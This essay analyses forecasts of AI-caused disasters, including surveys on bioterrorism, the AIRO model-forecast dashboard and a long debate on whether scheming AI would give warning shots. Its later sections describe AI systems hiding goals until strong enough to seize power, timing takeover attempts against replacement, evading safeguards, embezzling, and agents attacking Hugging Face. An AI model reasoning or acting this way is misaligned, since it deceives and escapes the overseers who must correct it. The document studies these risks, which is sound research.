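A later survey suggests that forecasters did not make that adjustment. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists after August 2025. The median estimate for 2028 was again 0.3%, although this question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The participants were different, so the comparison is rough, but it casts doubt on the 1.5% figure. People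 may agree in advance that a test result would be alarming, then find reasons not to be alarmed when it arrives.

Answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it. The non-profit Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks. Of those with the internet and AI models, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The median forecaster had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without it. Superforecasters came closest, with 16% and 8%, and virologists were furthest off, with 40% and 30%.

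After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a 2026 repeat of the trial found a fivefold advantage from AI. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it doesn't settle how much current models help.

Practical skill therefore limits this route, and safeguards could limit it further. The experts in the original study put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the two measures would remove about nine-tenths of the increase. A developer cannot enforce such restrictions once it publishes a model's weights, and the experts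 also considered a requirement to keep the weights of the most advanced models private.

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* covers a narrower event, an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist. Its model combines historical cases with expert judgement. If AI enabled an extra 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and passed a further test of its usefulness to attackers, the annual chance of such an epidemic might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The report equates this increase with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies around two million deaths per epidemic. The increase is similar in size to the one in the survey, but the two estimates are not independent. The GovAI report credits Bridget Williams and the Forecasting Research Institute for help with a forecasting survey.

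None of these figures measures the risk from AI alone. The surveys' baseline includes laboratory leaks and attacks that don't involve AI, so only the increase above it could be due to AI. The surveys also leave out smaller events, such as an outbreak that kills 200 people, which would be large enough to count in LEAP. After a real epidemic, investigators might never learn whether the culprit had used a chatbot, and so whether AI had helped cause it.

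### Finance

Finance is missing from LEAP's published ranking, although the Delphi panel rated it among the three most vulnerable sectors. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the Delphi experts were thinking largely of fraud, security flaws and system failures, which can be very costly without killing anybody.

A single large loss could occur if many banks and funds relied on similar models, because the models might all sell at the same moment and drive prices down. Exchanges can halt trading and central banks can lend, which limits the damage, and prices often recover. This makes the loss hard to measure as well as to attribute, and the same crash could count as a disaster under one forecasting question's rules but not another's.

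### How the threshold changes the likely cause

The limits on each kind of event suggest which thresholds it could plausibly reach. The entries below are judgements, not published forecasts.

| Domain | 50 deaths | $1 billion of damage | $100 billion of damage | 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure errors | Yes | Yes | Only in a very long or wide failure | Very unlikely |
| Cyberattacks | Through hospitals or utilities | Yes | Possible with a destructive worm | Very unlikely |
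| Military systems | Yes | Yes | Only through a wider war | Only through a wider war |
| Transport | Yes | Yes | Very unlikely | No |
| Epidemics | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finance | Not directly | If market losses count | If market losses count | No |

The first disaster to reach the lowest death threshold could be any of several ordinary kinds of accident, and is unlikely to be a rare epidemic. At 100,000 deaths, epidemics and wars are almost the only candidates. LEAP's ranking therefore makes sense for its threshold of 50 deaths, but a ranking for AIRO's threshold of 100,000 would probably put weaponisation near the top.

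For forecasting questions that count $1 billion of damage as a disaster, a computer failure or cyberattack seems the most likely to come first, because either can do that much damage within days without killing anybody.

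## Forecasts made by AI models

Human panels have rarely given separate probabilities for each kind of disaster, partly because forecasting every cause, date and severity takes so much work. AI models can easily answer hundreds of such questions. On AIRO, a dashboard that the Forecasting Research Institute launched on 11 September 2026, four models forecast epidemics, cyber incidents and other harms from AI, as well as global catastrophes.

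### How AIRO works

The institute takes the four highest-scoring models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, and allows only one model per family. At launch they were GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5. A company can have more than one family, so OpenAI and Anthropic each made two of the four.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that the system runs every week. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the results and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The dashboard shows each model's forecasts and their median, which for four forecasts is the average of the middle two.

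Astral Codex Ten tested a forecasting tool from the startup FutureSearch by asking how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the tool had started three subagents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it gave a probability of 7%. Its explanation was that a cure would have to work against more than 200 viruses, pass its trials and be adopted by people who seldom bother to prevent a mild illness. A model can break an AI catastrophe into steps in the same way, but there is much less data on each step.

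AIRO's questions about global catastrophe have deadlines ranging from six months away to 2100. The models also forecast "AI-enabled human disempowerment", in which humanity could lose control of its future without mass deaths.

### Smaller harms

AIRO forecasts the cumulative harm from AI-related incidents below the level of global catastrophe. The categories include human-caused epidemics, cyber incidents and misalignment incidents, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. Each category has several severity thresholds, and deaths, illness or economic damage can meet them. For instance, $220 billion of damage counts the same as 100,000 deaths. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) puts the bottom of the scale at about a billion pounds or a thousand lives.

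The harm is cumulative, so many small incidents can together reach a threshold, as in the Delphi study. The LEAP experts' forecasts of cybercrime losses under rapid AI progress add up to about $240 billion for 2026 to 2030. If AIRO counted all of those losses as AI-related, its models could forecast harm equivalent to 100,000 deaths by 2030 without forecasting any serious disaster.

The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of AIRO gave no values for these smaller harms and referred readers to the dashboard. If the models are consistent, the ensemble gives each smaller harm from AI at least the same probability as a global catastrophe from AI, which it puts at 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050. These minimums are very weak, since the LEAP answers imply roughly a 15% chance by 2031 of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage.

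### Global catastrophe

These are the ensemble's forecasts from 10 September 2026. The last column spreads the AI risk evenly over the years since the previous deadline.

| Deadline | Caused by AI | Any cause | AI risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| End of 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% | 0.14% |
| End of 2050 | 6% | 8.5% | 0.29% |
| End of 2100 | 12.3% | 19% | 0.14% |

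The yearly risk that the models forecast is tiny at first, peaks between 2031 and 2050, and then halves. This pattern may reflect an assumption that AI is most dangerous when it first becomes very powerful. The fall after 2050 may also reflect uncertainty about how dangerous AI is, which tends to lower later yearly rates.

LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030, close to AIRO's figure, but at only 2% by 2050. The yearly risk in their forecasts stays between about 0.06% and 0.09% for the rest of the century, so the experts and the models disagree most about the 2030s and 2040s. They largely agree about other dangers. Subtracting the chance of an AI catastrophe from the chance of a catastrophe from any cause leaves 2.5 percentage points by 2050 for AIRO and 2.2 for LEAP.

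The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The middle two must average about 6%, and neither can exceed 7.5%, so both must be at least about 4.5%. Opus 5 is therefore the outlier. Fable 5.1, from the same company, gave a risk at least about three times as high.

On 23 September, Harford put AIRO's AI forecast for 2050 at less than 5%, while its forecast for any cause was still 8.5%. A weekly update may have lowered the AI forecast, which could happen if one model reduced its answer by two or three percentage points.

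### If AI improves faster than expected

AIRO also tests how the models' risk forecasts depend on AI progress. Each model forecasts the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index six months ahead, then forecasts the risks again assuming a higher or lower score. The median forecast of the top score for 10 March 2027 was 176. When each model assumed its own 75th-percentile score, which it gave a one-in-four chance of being exceeded, the ensemble's forecast of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would raise 0.47% to about 0.67%.

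This is a large effect for six months of progress. If risk rises with the score, the fastest quarter of outcomes must have at least 1.42 times the average risk, and so account for at least 36% of the total (0.25 × 1.42). The other three-quarters would then have an average risk of at most 0.40%. The gap between LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios is wider, at fivefold, but those scenarios differ greatly, whereas AIRO compares the models' ordinary forecast with one that assumes somewhat faster progress.

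It isn't clear that the models handle conditional forecasts well. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the institute's tests around late 2025, AI models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions and seemed not to fully understand the concept. Experts at the institute thought that the models had since improved but were still worse than top superforecasters. They also said that an AI told to adopt the views of people who expect very rapid progress just raises its estimates on every AI question, without working out what follows from those views. The same tendency could partly explain the factor of 1.42.

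Even a good conditional forecast would not show that faster progress *causes* the extra risk. To study causal forecasts, the institute uses Freeciv, a strategy game modelled on Civilization. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what difference it makes, then check the AI's forecast against the result. They can't do this with real events, so the results will help only if skill at forecasting the game carries over to the real world.

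### The evidence that AI models forecast well

The institute trusts AIRO mainly because of the models' performance on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting skill. According to Epoch AI, the questions concern events whose outcomes nobody yet knows, so the models cannot have memorised the answers. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and software generates the rest from databases on subjects such as share prices. ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where an event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

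Superforecasters still had a modest lead over AI models in October 2025, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?* They scored 0.081 and the best model scored 0.101, where lower is better. At the rate of improvement then, the models would have caught up around November 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that they probably caught up sooner.

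AI systems also did well in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants. When it ended on 5 September 2026 they had taken first, second and fifth place, the Hindustan Times reports. One developer behind Preseen, an AI forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months. (With so many people running trading bots, some of the largest gains will be luck.)

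These results have several weaknesses. De Neufville (2026) points out in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that parity on ForecastBench means only that the two groups' scores are statistically indistinguishable. He works with Preseen and now takes AI forecasters seriously, but he compares their recent tournament successes to exhibition results. The cup's best systems also have specialised tools and data, and Astral Codex Ten estimates that general models like those in AIRO are about six months behind them.

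Professional forecasters had won every earlier Metaculus comparison. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of 11 Metaculus analyses up to May, reports that a team of professionals beat a team of the best bots in four consecutive quarterly contests, the last in 2025. It projects that simple bots will overtake the professionals around June 2027.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the dispute, objects that the human scores on ForecastBench are out of date. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* says the scores come from a single exercise in 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how the human forecasters would have done on newer questions. That estimate becomes less reliable every month.

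Another objection is that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on its market questions, so an AI could do well on them mainly by staying close to that price. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, calculated that by 11 August, 442 of the forecasters with enough resolved questions to test had scored worse than the price, and none had reliably beaten it, including the superforecasters. Staying close to the price would be little help in forecasting a serious AI disaster, for which the only prices come from markets with a handful of traders.

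### Rare events and distant dates

ForecastBench scores are very weak evidence of how well a forecaster judges small probabilities. If many events each have a true probability of 0.5% and a forecaster gives each one 5%, the tenfold error adds only (0.05 − 0.005)², or about 0.002, to the forecaster's average Brier score. That is a tenth of the gap between the superforecasters and the best model in October 2025. A model could therefore match superforecasters on the benchmark and still misjudge the probability of catastrophes by a factor of ten.

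Tournament experience is also a poor guide to forecasting rare events, because tournaments reward caution about extreme probabilities. *AI forecasting in 2026* found that 38% of the winning bots in autumn 2025 had a fixed minimum and maximum for their probabilities, which limited the damage from any single confident mistake. A bot with a minimum of 1% could not produce AIRO's 0.47%.

Long-range forecasts are even harder to check. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* noted in 2026 that the resolved questions were mostly those with the shortest deadlines. Researchers can't easily make up for the lack of long-range results by asking a model to "predict" events since 2000, because its training data already covers them. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which models told to act as if they lacked such information still did not forecast like models that actually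 lacked it. A fair test would need a model trained only on text from before the events.

AI progress is also hard to forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. Some experts count these underestimates as one large error, because AI abilities tend to improve together, and expect later forecasts to be better. Others suspect that starting from historical rates works badly for AI, though it works well in most fields. If AIRO's models also underestimate AI progress, they may underestimate how soon AI will be capable of causing a large disaster.

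### Borrowed opinions

Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question, the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The models' answers may be similar because the models learned from the same human writing.

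The models had no web access, so their answers came from training. They referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations, and Kauk concludes that their answers are unlikely to be independent judgements. AIRO's forecast from four models may likewise be closer to one or two independent opinions than four. AIRO's models search the web for each question, which may add to the problem, since a search for the risk of an AI catastrophe will probably turn up LEAP's 2% and other published estimates. The large gap between Opus 5 and the other three shows that the models are not all just repeating the same estimates.

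Kauk's other results do not rule out some independent judgement by the models. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher risk estimates, from a typical 7% for the cheapest to 13.2% for the most expensive. Their estimates may reflect a better understanding of what AI can do, or may just reproduce the views of worried experts more faithfully. Asking models to reason for longer barely changed their best estimates but raised the upper end of their plausible range.

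The study also found that only about half of the variation in single answers reflected lasting differences between models and their settings. The rest was random and appeared when the same model answered the same question again. Averaging five answers removed most of this noise. The fall in AIRO's 2050 forecast during September could therefore be noise, as could many of its other weekly changes. Newly released models will also replace older ones in the ensemble, which can move the forecast when nothing else has changed.

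The institute could test AIRO soonest on smaller harms with short deadlines, such as a billion dollars of cyber damage within six months. A few years of such questions would show whether events given a 5% probability happen about 5% of the time. Because the weekly forecasts overlap, a hundred of them would count as far fewer than a hundred separate tests.

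## Why researchers disagree about whether smaller disasters will come first

By the LEAP experts' figures, an AI disaster short of a global catastrophe is about 30 times as likely by 2050 as a global catastrophe. Most technologies similarly have many small accidents for every large one. Some AI safety researchers doubt that this pattern holds for the danger that worries them most, an AI system that hides its goals until it is strong enough to act on them. Such a system might avoid causing small disasters because they would expose it.

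The most detailed public exchange on this question dates from 2020. Evan Hubinger, now at Anthropic, had argued that a deceptive AI system would probably give no warning. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, disagreed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, agreed with Hubinger on one central point, that there could be no warning even without a sudden jump in what AI can do.

### What each side means by a warning

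Part of the dispute was about what "warning shot" meant. Hubinger would count something as a warning shot for deception only if a deployed AI system caused obvious real-world harm by deceiving people, so deception found in a laboratory test would not count. Shah did count laboratory findings, because he cared about whether the evidence could bring experts to agree on a danger. One of his examples was a program that played a boat-racing game by circling to collect points instead of finishing the race.

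Kokotajlo had assumed that an event would count as a warning shot only if somebody died or lost millions of dollars. He also distinguished "strong" warning shots, in which an AI system tries to take over the world and fails. During the exchange he moved towards Shah's broader usage, because Shah talked to more AI experts than he did. He raised his probability of a warning shot to match, though his view of what AI systems would do had hardly changed.

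The table applies these definitions to four invented events.

| Event | Serious AI disaster? | Hubinger, for deception | Shah | Kokotajlo, "strong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory test shows that a model hides its abilities | No | No | Yes, if it convinces experts | No |
| Terrorists use a chatbot to start an epidemic that kills 10,000 people | Yes | No | Perhaps, for misuse | No |
| A company's AI system secretly embezzles $5 million | No, too small | Yes | Yes | No |
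| An AI system hides its aims, tries to seize power, kills 2,000 people and fails | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Somebody could therefore expect a serious AI disaster within ten years and still expect no warning shot for deception. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, come close to this position. In *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), they answer the question with "maybe" and give no probability. They argue that an AI system capable of killing everybody would not make clumsy mistakes first, so any clear disaster would almost certainly come from a much weaker system, such as one used by a terrorist to make a biological weapon. They also doubt that harm grows in proportion to ability, since an AI system a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. They think there may be no stage at which AI systems are alarming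 but still too weak to be dangerous.

### Shah's probabilities

Kokotajlo suggested that they compare probabilities for different kinds of warning shot, and Shah gave these.

| Kind of event | Shah's examples | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, with little effect on caution | A robot hand placed so that it only seems to be grasping a ball | Already happened |
| Minor, with some damage, mostly to trust | A cleaning robot sweeps dust under the rug, knowing that its owner would object | 95% |
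| Moderate, comparable to a crime | An AI system in charge of a company embezzles money or runs a Ponzi scheme | 90% |
| Major, with heavy damage and huge news coverage | An AI system blows up an "enemy building" and hides the plan from its users | 60% |
| "Strong" | An AI system tries to take over the world and fails | 20% |

Shah's forecasts are conditional on AI improving without sudden jumps, and on people not having solved the underlying problem by the time AI systems capable of that level of harm are doing a significant amount of work. If there were a 50% chance that both conditions would hold, the 60% would contribute 30 percentage points to an overall forecast of major harm.

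The second assumption also changes from row to row, since AI systems will be able to embezzle money before they can seize power. Subtracting one row from the next therefore doesn't give the chance that the worst event falls between them, although it does for the two Metaculus questions on AI malfunction.

Shah's 60% is the closest of the five to a forecast of a serious AI disaster, but blowing up a building might not kill 50 people. More importantly, he was forecasting only deliberate harm by AI systems, which leaves out the infrastructure errors and human-directed cyberattacks that LEAP's forecasters mentioned most. He gave a failed takeover 20% largely because he thought it unlikely but couldn't rule it out, and so didn't want to give an extreme number. That figure excludes cases in which rival AI systems stop each other, because people would already have lost control by then.

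Eli Lifland, another forecaster, put the chance of at least one warning shot at 75%. He wrote this quickly, as one step in a longer calculation, and called his numbers very rough. He expected a fairly fast takeoff from roughly human ability to far beyond it, but thought even a fast takeoff would probably bring significant warning shots. He had also recently come to think that an event could matter without resembling researchers' worst fears, if it made people afraid of AI. An epidemic caused by misuse of AI could do that, so his 75% is compatible with Hubinger's expectation that deception will bring no warning.

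### Whether abilities will grow gradually

Shah expects harmful deception to come early because he expects abilities to grow gradually, so AI systems should be able to fool a manager before they can fool a government. He compared AI systems with people, who deceive one another all the time without waiting until they can take over the world. In one example, an AI system tricks a chief executive into giving it all the company's money, which it spends on something else.

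Kokotajlo objected that the executive would try to recover the money and would at least shut the system down, so a system with longer plans would gain little from the trick. He allowed for exceptions, since the system might use the money to set up a copy of itself in a country where the executive couldn't reach it, or might have a short-term goal and be indifferent to what happened afterwards. He agreed with Shah that such frauds were to be expected if progress was slow and spread over many different AI systems, but he put most of the probability on other scenarios.

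A sudden jump in AI ability would shorten or remove the period in which AI systems are dangerous but beatable. The usual explanation for such a jump is self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better ones. The blogger titotal, who thinks an extremely rapid jump is very unlikely, points out that there would still be a period before it. If self-improvement takes off only above some level of ability, systems just below that level could still do serious damage.

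A jump from ordinary AI to superintelligence in 2035 would leave little time for a failed takeover beforehand. But AI systems would already have been running hospitals, power networks and weapons for nine years, and many of the disasters that forecasters expect would come from those systems. The possibility of such a jump is therefore an objection to only part of LEAP's 62%.

### Whether a capable system would wait

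Kokotajlo's main argument is that even if AI abilities grow smoothly, the first takeover attempt anybody sees could be one that works. He distinguished three abilities: taking over the world, deceiving people, and knowing whether you are strong enough to take over. An AI system that gained the last two first would know that it was too weak, hide its intentions and wait until it could succeed. He compared this to sailors planning a mutiny, who keep quiet until morale is low and enough of the crew have joined them, so the captain gets no warning even though the danger has grown gradually.

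Shah accepted the comparison for attempts to take over the world, but he didn't think it helped much in predicting the future, because he believed few people expected failed takeovers anyway. Kokotajlo thought some did, including the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, though he wasn't certain he had understood Christiano correctly. They still disagreed about whether an AI system patient enough to hide a plan for world domination would also hold back from fraud, theft and other smaller deceptions.

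Waiting could be a bad strategy for a model with its own goals. AI companies replace their models often, so the model might lose its only chance, and a rival AI system might act first. But suppose a system has a 10% chance of success now and would have an 80% chance in three years. Waiting is better unless the chance that it will still be running then, with the same goals, is 12.5% or less, because 0.125 × 0.8 = 0.1. Frequent replacement therefore matters most for systems whose chances would improve little with time.

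Hubinger also replied that replacement might not matter, because a model would lose nothing by giving way to a successor with the same goals.

### Why the overconfident would act first

People who expect early failures put a lot of weight on how hard it is to judge your own strength. titotal's version of the argument is named after Leeroy Jenkins, a World of Warcraft player who, in a well-known video, charges in alone while his teammates are carefully planning an attack and gets everybody killed. Among many scheming AI systems, the first to attack would probably be the one that had most overestimated its chances, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated what the prize is worth. That system would probably also be worse than the others at carrying out the attack.

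In titotal's simplest model, a thousand AI systems all need ten years of preparation to have a good chance of defeating humanity. Each system estimates how long it needs and attacks when that time is up. The estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of two years, so the first attack typically comes in less than four years.

The result depends heavily on whether the systems' errors are independent. The table gives the average time of the first attack for different numbers of systems. The last column shows the case where shared errors account for nine-tenths of the variance in the systems' estimates, as might happen if they were close copies.

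| Number of systems | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5 years | 8.0 years |
| 10 | 6.9 years | 9.0 years |
| 3 | 8.3 years | 9.5 years |

With a thousand independent systems, the first attack comes about six and a half years too early. If the systems share most of their error, it comes only two years too early on average and could easily come late. The argument is therefore strongest if there are many different AI systems, which Hubinger didn't expect.

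The speed of progress matters too. In one of titotal's later models, companies release better systems over five years, and the preparation an attack needs falls from ten years to one. The median first attack comes after 1.7 years, from a system that has underestimated the time it needs by more than seven years. The pattern reverses only if early systems need far longer to prepare. If the time needed starts at 100 years and falls to one over half a century, even the overconfident early systems are still preparing when much better ones arrive and win. If it starts at 70 years, a premature attack comes first again.

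Some AI systems might refuse to attack until they were nearly certain of success, but a single less cautious system could cause a smaller disaster first. Even a system with a one-in-a-million chance of success might attack if it valued success highly enough and expected somebody to shut it down.

None of these models includes the size of the attack. A system that strikes after a third of the preparation it needs may do nothing worse than trigger an alarm in a data centre. So the argument gives much stronger support to the claim that failed attempts will precede successful ones than to the claim that a failed attempt will kill 50 people.

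### Whether AI systems will be alike

Hubinger originally argued that there would be no warning because advanced AI systems would be similar to one another. Training an advanced model costs far more than running it, so he expected most organisations to license or adapt the first advanced system instead of building their own. Any competitors would copy a method that had already worked, because a failed training run would be expensive. Developers would also use the first system to help build its successors, which could pass on its flaws. If the first advanced system was deceptive, nearly all of them would be, and they could coordinate and act at once.

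Shah replied that systems built with the same algorithms could still turn out differently, because companies would train them further for different jobs. He also listed ways a warning could come about. A system might do something alarming through incompetence, or get caught deceiving people. A competent system might try something unlikely to succeed because its developer was about to replace it. A person or another AI system might also expose a system's deception. He thought similarity between systems would prevent only exposure by another AI system.

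Hubinger disagreed about two of the other points. He argued that a coordinated attack would be harder to bungle, and that a system whose successor shared its goals would have no reason to attempt something unlikely to succeed. He agreed that similarity between AI systems made little difference to whether people could demonstrate deception in a laboratory, but he didn't call such a demonstration a warning shot.

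Kokotajlo supported Hubinger's argument with the history of military aircraft. Almost all fighters were light biplanes in the First World War and metal monoplanes in the Second, when the Messerschmitt, the Spitfire and the Zero differed only in detail. He argued that rival designs compete closely only when they are about equally good, and that otherwise everyone soon adopts the better one. Another participant pointed out that the Manhattan Project developed two quite different atomic bombs at once because nobody was sure which would work.

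Evidence since 2020 is mixed. Most organisations use other companies' models, but many companies now build advanced models and replace them every few months, so there is no single system for everybody to copy. But models from different developers gave similar answers in Kauk's survey on extinction risk. This suggests that separate companies can produce models that err in the same direction, though similar opinions aren't the same as shared goals.

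Similarity between AI systems has the opposite effect on ordinary accidents. Suppose 500 hospitals use one AI system to check drug doses, and the system has a rare fault. One death for every ten hospitals, or 50 in total, would be enough for a serious AI disaster. If the hospitals were split equally among ten systems and only one had the fault, reaching 50 deaths would take a death in every hospital that used it. A world of near-identical AI systems could therefore have fewer failed plots and more mass accidents.

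### Safeguards that stop only weak attempts

AI companies try to catch harmful behaviour before it does damage, and this could prevent early failures. Suppose that over some period weak AI systems make 100 harmful attempts and strong ones make two, and that company safeguards stop half of the strong attempts. If the safeguards also stop 90% of the weak attempts, an average of ten weak attempts and one strong one get through, so the first harm will probably come from a weak system. If they stop 99.9% of the weak attempts, there is only about a 10% chance that any get through, and the first harm is much more likely to come from a strong system.

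The better the safeguards are against weak systems, and the more slowly they fall behind as AI improves, the more dangerous the first failure is likely to be. A strategic AI system would add to this effect by holding back for as long as it expected to be caught. Safeguards also weaken the argument that overconfident systems will cause smaller disasters first, because a developer could notice and stop a system that acts too early before it kills anyone.

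The filter works much less well, however, on models whose weights anybody can download. When it does block an attempt, the company's staff see it and can publish what happened. Shah would count that as a warning shot, but Hubinger would not. Blocked attempts don't count toward forecasts of a serious AI disaster, and good safeguards should lower those forecasts unless they lead companies to trust their systems with more dangerous work.

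### Disasters that need no scheming

Most of this dispute doesn't apply to misuse and accidents. An AI system doesn't need hidden goals to help a criminal, and overconfident people are common. In titotal's example, two groups each plan to seize a small country with AI-controlled drones. One correctly believes that it needs ten years of testing. The other, misled by hype, thinks one year is enough, so it attacks first and fails. Few people want to rule the world, but far more would like to rob a bank or take over a billion-dollar company. Those aims are also easier, so somebody should achieve them earlier.

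Hackers have disrupted critical infrastructure without AI. In 2015 they cut off power to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States. The company shut the pipeline down, causing shortages across the region, and paid a ransom of $4.4 million. AI only has to make such attacks larger, or let more people carry them out, to turn them into serious AI disasters. It could also help defenders, if AI companies let infrastructure operators use new models to find weaknesses before attackers do. Researchers disagree about which effect will be stronger.

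Well-meaning AI systems can cause disasters too. A military drone that tries to kill only enemy soldiers could mistake a paintball club for a platoon. Yudkowsky and Soares don't dispute this, and if smaller disasters do come first, they expect them to be of this kind. The view that the first harm will come from misuse or error is therefore compatible with the view that a scheming superintelligence would give no warning, and people who hold either view could accept LEAP's 62%.

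Solving alignment first would prevent the harms that Shah was forecasting, which AI systems cause deliberately, but leave much of what LEAP's forecasters described. Shah allowed for the possibility that researchers would solve alignment first, or that it was never a serious problem. The AI optimists Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose think AI systems are likely to be safe by default, in which case there might be no rogue AI to cause a disaster. But an AI system that reliably does what its user wants is just as useful to a criminal unless it also refuses criminal requests, and it can still make mistakes, such as misreading a radar screen.

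Shah avoided assuming that an existential catastrophe happens and then asking what came before it. Catastrophes are more likely in worlds without earlier warnings, because warnings help people prevent them. Someone who reasons backwards from a catastrophe will therefore tend to underestimate how often smaller disasters happen in worlds that survive.

### How the argument has shifted

Early writing on AI risk, particularly by Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, often assumed that a situation that seemed fine would become unrecoverable very quickly. Before the summer of 2026, some safety writers were already arguing that this assumption looked weaker. Developers retrain and replace models so often that any one model may not have time to carry out a long plan. Models are also excellent at some tasks and poor at others, so one could be able to start an attack but not finish it. Progress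 might stall for a while at a dangerous level. And researchers had already seen models deceive people and fake obedience in tests. These writers didn't claim that a public failure was likely, only that its probability was too high to ignore.

One essay had made this case before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Its readers later commented that the attack seemed to match what the essay had described, a public display of misaligned behaviour far short of an existential catastrophe. None of them gave a new probability for something worse.

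The attack is hard to classify under Hubinger's definition. OpenAI was testing the agents, not selling them to customers, so they were not deployed in the ordinary sense, but they did real harm outside the laboratory. The attack better supports Shah's view that AI systems would misbehave visibly while people could still defeat them. It is weaker evidence about Kokotajlo's argument, because a system that was successfully hiding its aims and waiting would not have taken part.

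Some supporters of an immediate halt to the development of more general AI, writing after the summer's first attacks, still found it quite plausible that no warning shot would succeed. They counted a warning shot as successful only if it happened early enough, was sudden and shocking, was clearly the work of AI, and led to effective action. They thought cyberattacks on critical infrastructure were plausible, and pointed out that such attacks had already happened without AI. Their pessimism was mostly about the response to a disaster, so it is no reason to lower a forecast of the disaster itself.

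## Two studies in which sceptics and worried experts forecast a first disaster

People who argue about whether smaller AI disasters will come first rarely say how much one would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two studies in which forecasters estimated how likely certain early AI disasters were, and how each would change their estimate of the chance that AI eventually destroys humanity.

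### The adversarial collaboration

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the institute brought together 11 sceptics and 11 people worried about AI for eight weeks in April and May 2023 to find out what evidence would settle their dispute. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all 11 had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the institute's 2022 tournament. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. The organisers found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and through the wider effective altruism movement.

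Both groups estimated the probability that, by 2100, AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover for a million years. Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments accurately, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason for the gap.

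The participants and organisers came up with about 250 events that might change people's minds, nearly all with a 2030 deadline. The organisers turned 37 of these into forecasting questions. For each event, participants estimated its probability and the probability of existential catastrophe if it happened. The organisers then calculated what each person's answers implied about the probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

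### Escalating warning shots

Several of the 37 events were AI disasters. One, called "escalating warning shots", requires two disasters by 2030. The first must kill at least 10,000 people or do at least $1 billion of damage within three days. A larger one must follow within three years, with at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage, again within three days.

Misuse counts if AI made the disaster possible, so a terrorist's AI-designed bioweapon would qualify if it were much more dangerous than anything the terrorist could have built without AI. AI drones in Ukraine would not qualify, because similar violence could have happened without them. A fall in a company's market value does not count as damage. More than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers would have to agree that the disaster would not have reached the threshold without advances in AI since 2022.

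Participants answered this question twice, once in about ten minutes and once in about an hour. The table also shows two events they forecast only in the ten-minute format. One is a single warning shot that causes more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days. In the other, AI plays an essential part in at least half of the ten most expensive cyberattacks before 2030, and a cybersecurity breach kills or injures at least 100 people. All figures are medians.

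| Event by 2030 | Worried: chance of event | Worried: catastrophe if it happens | Worried: catastrophe if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: catastrophe if it happens | Sceptics: catastrophe if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
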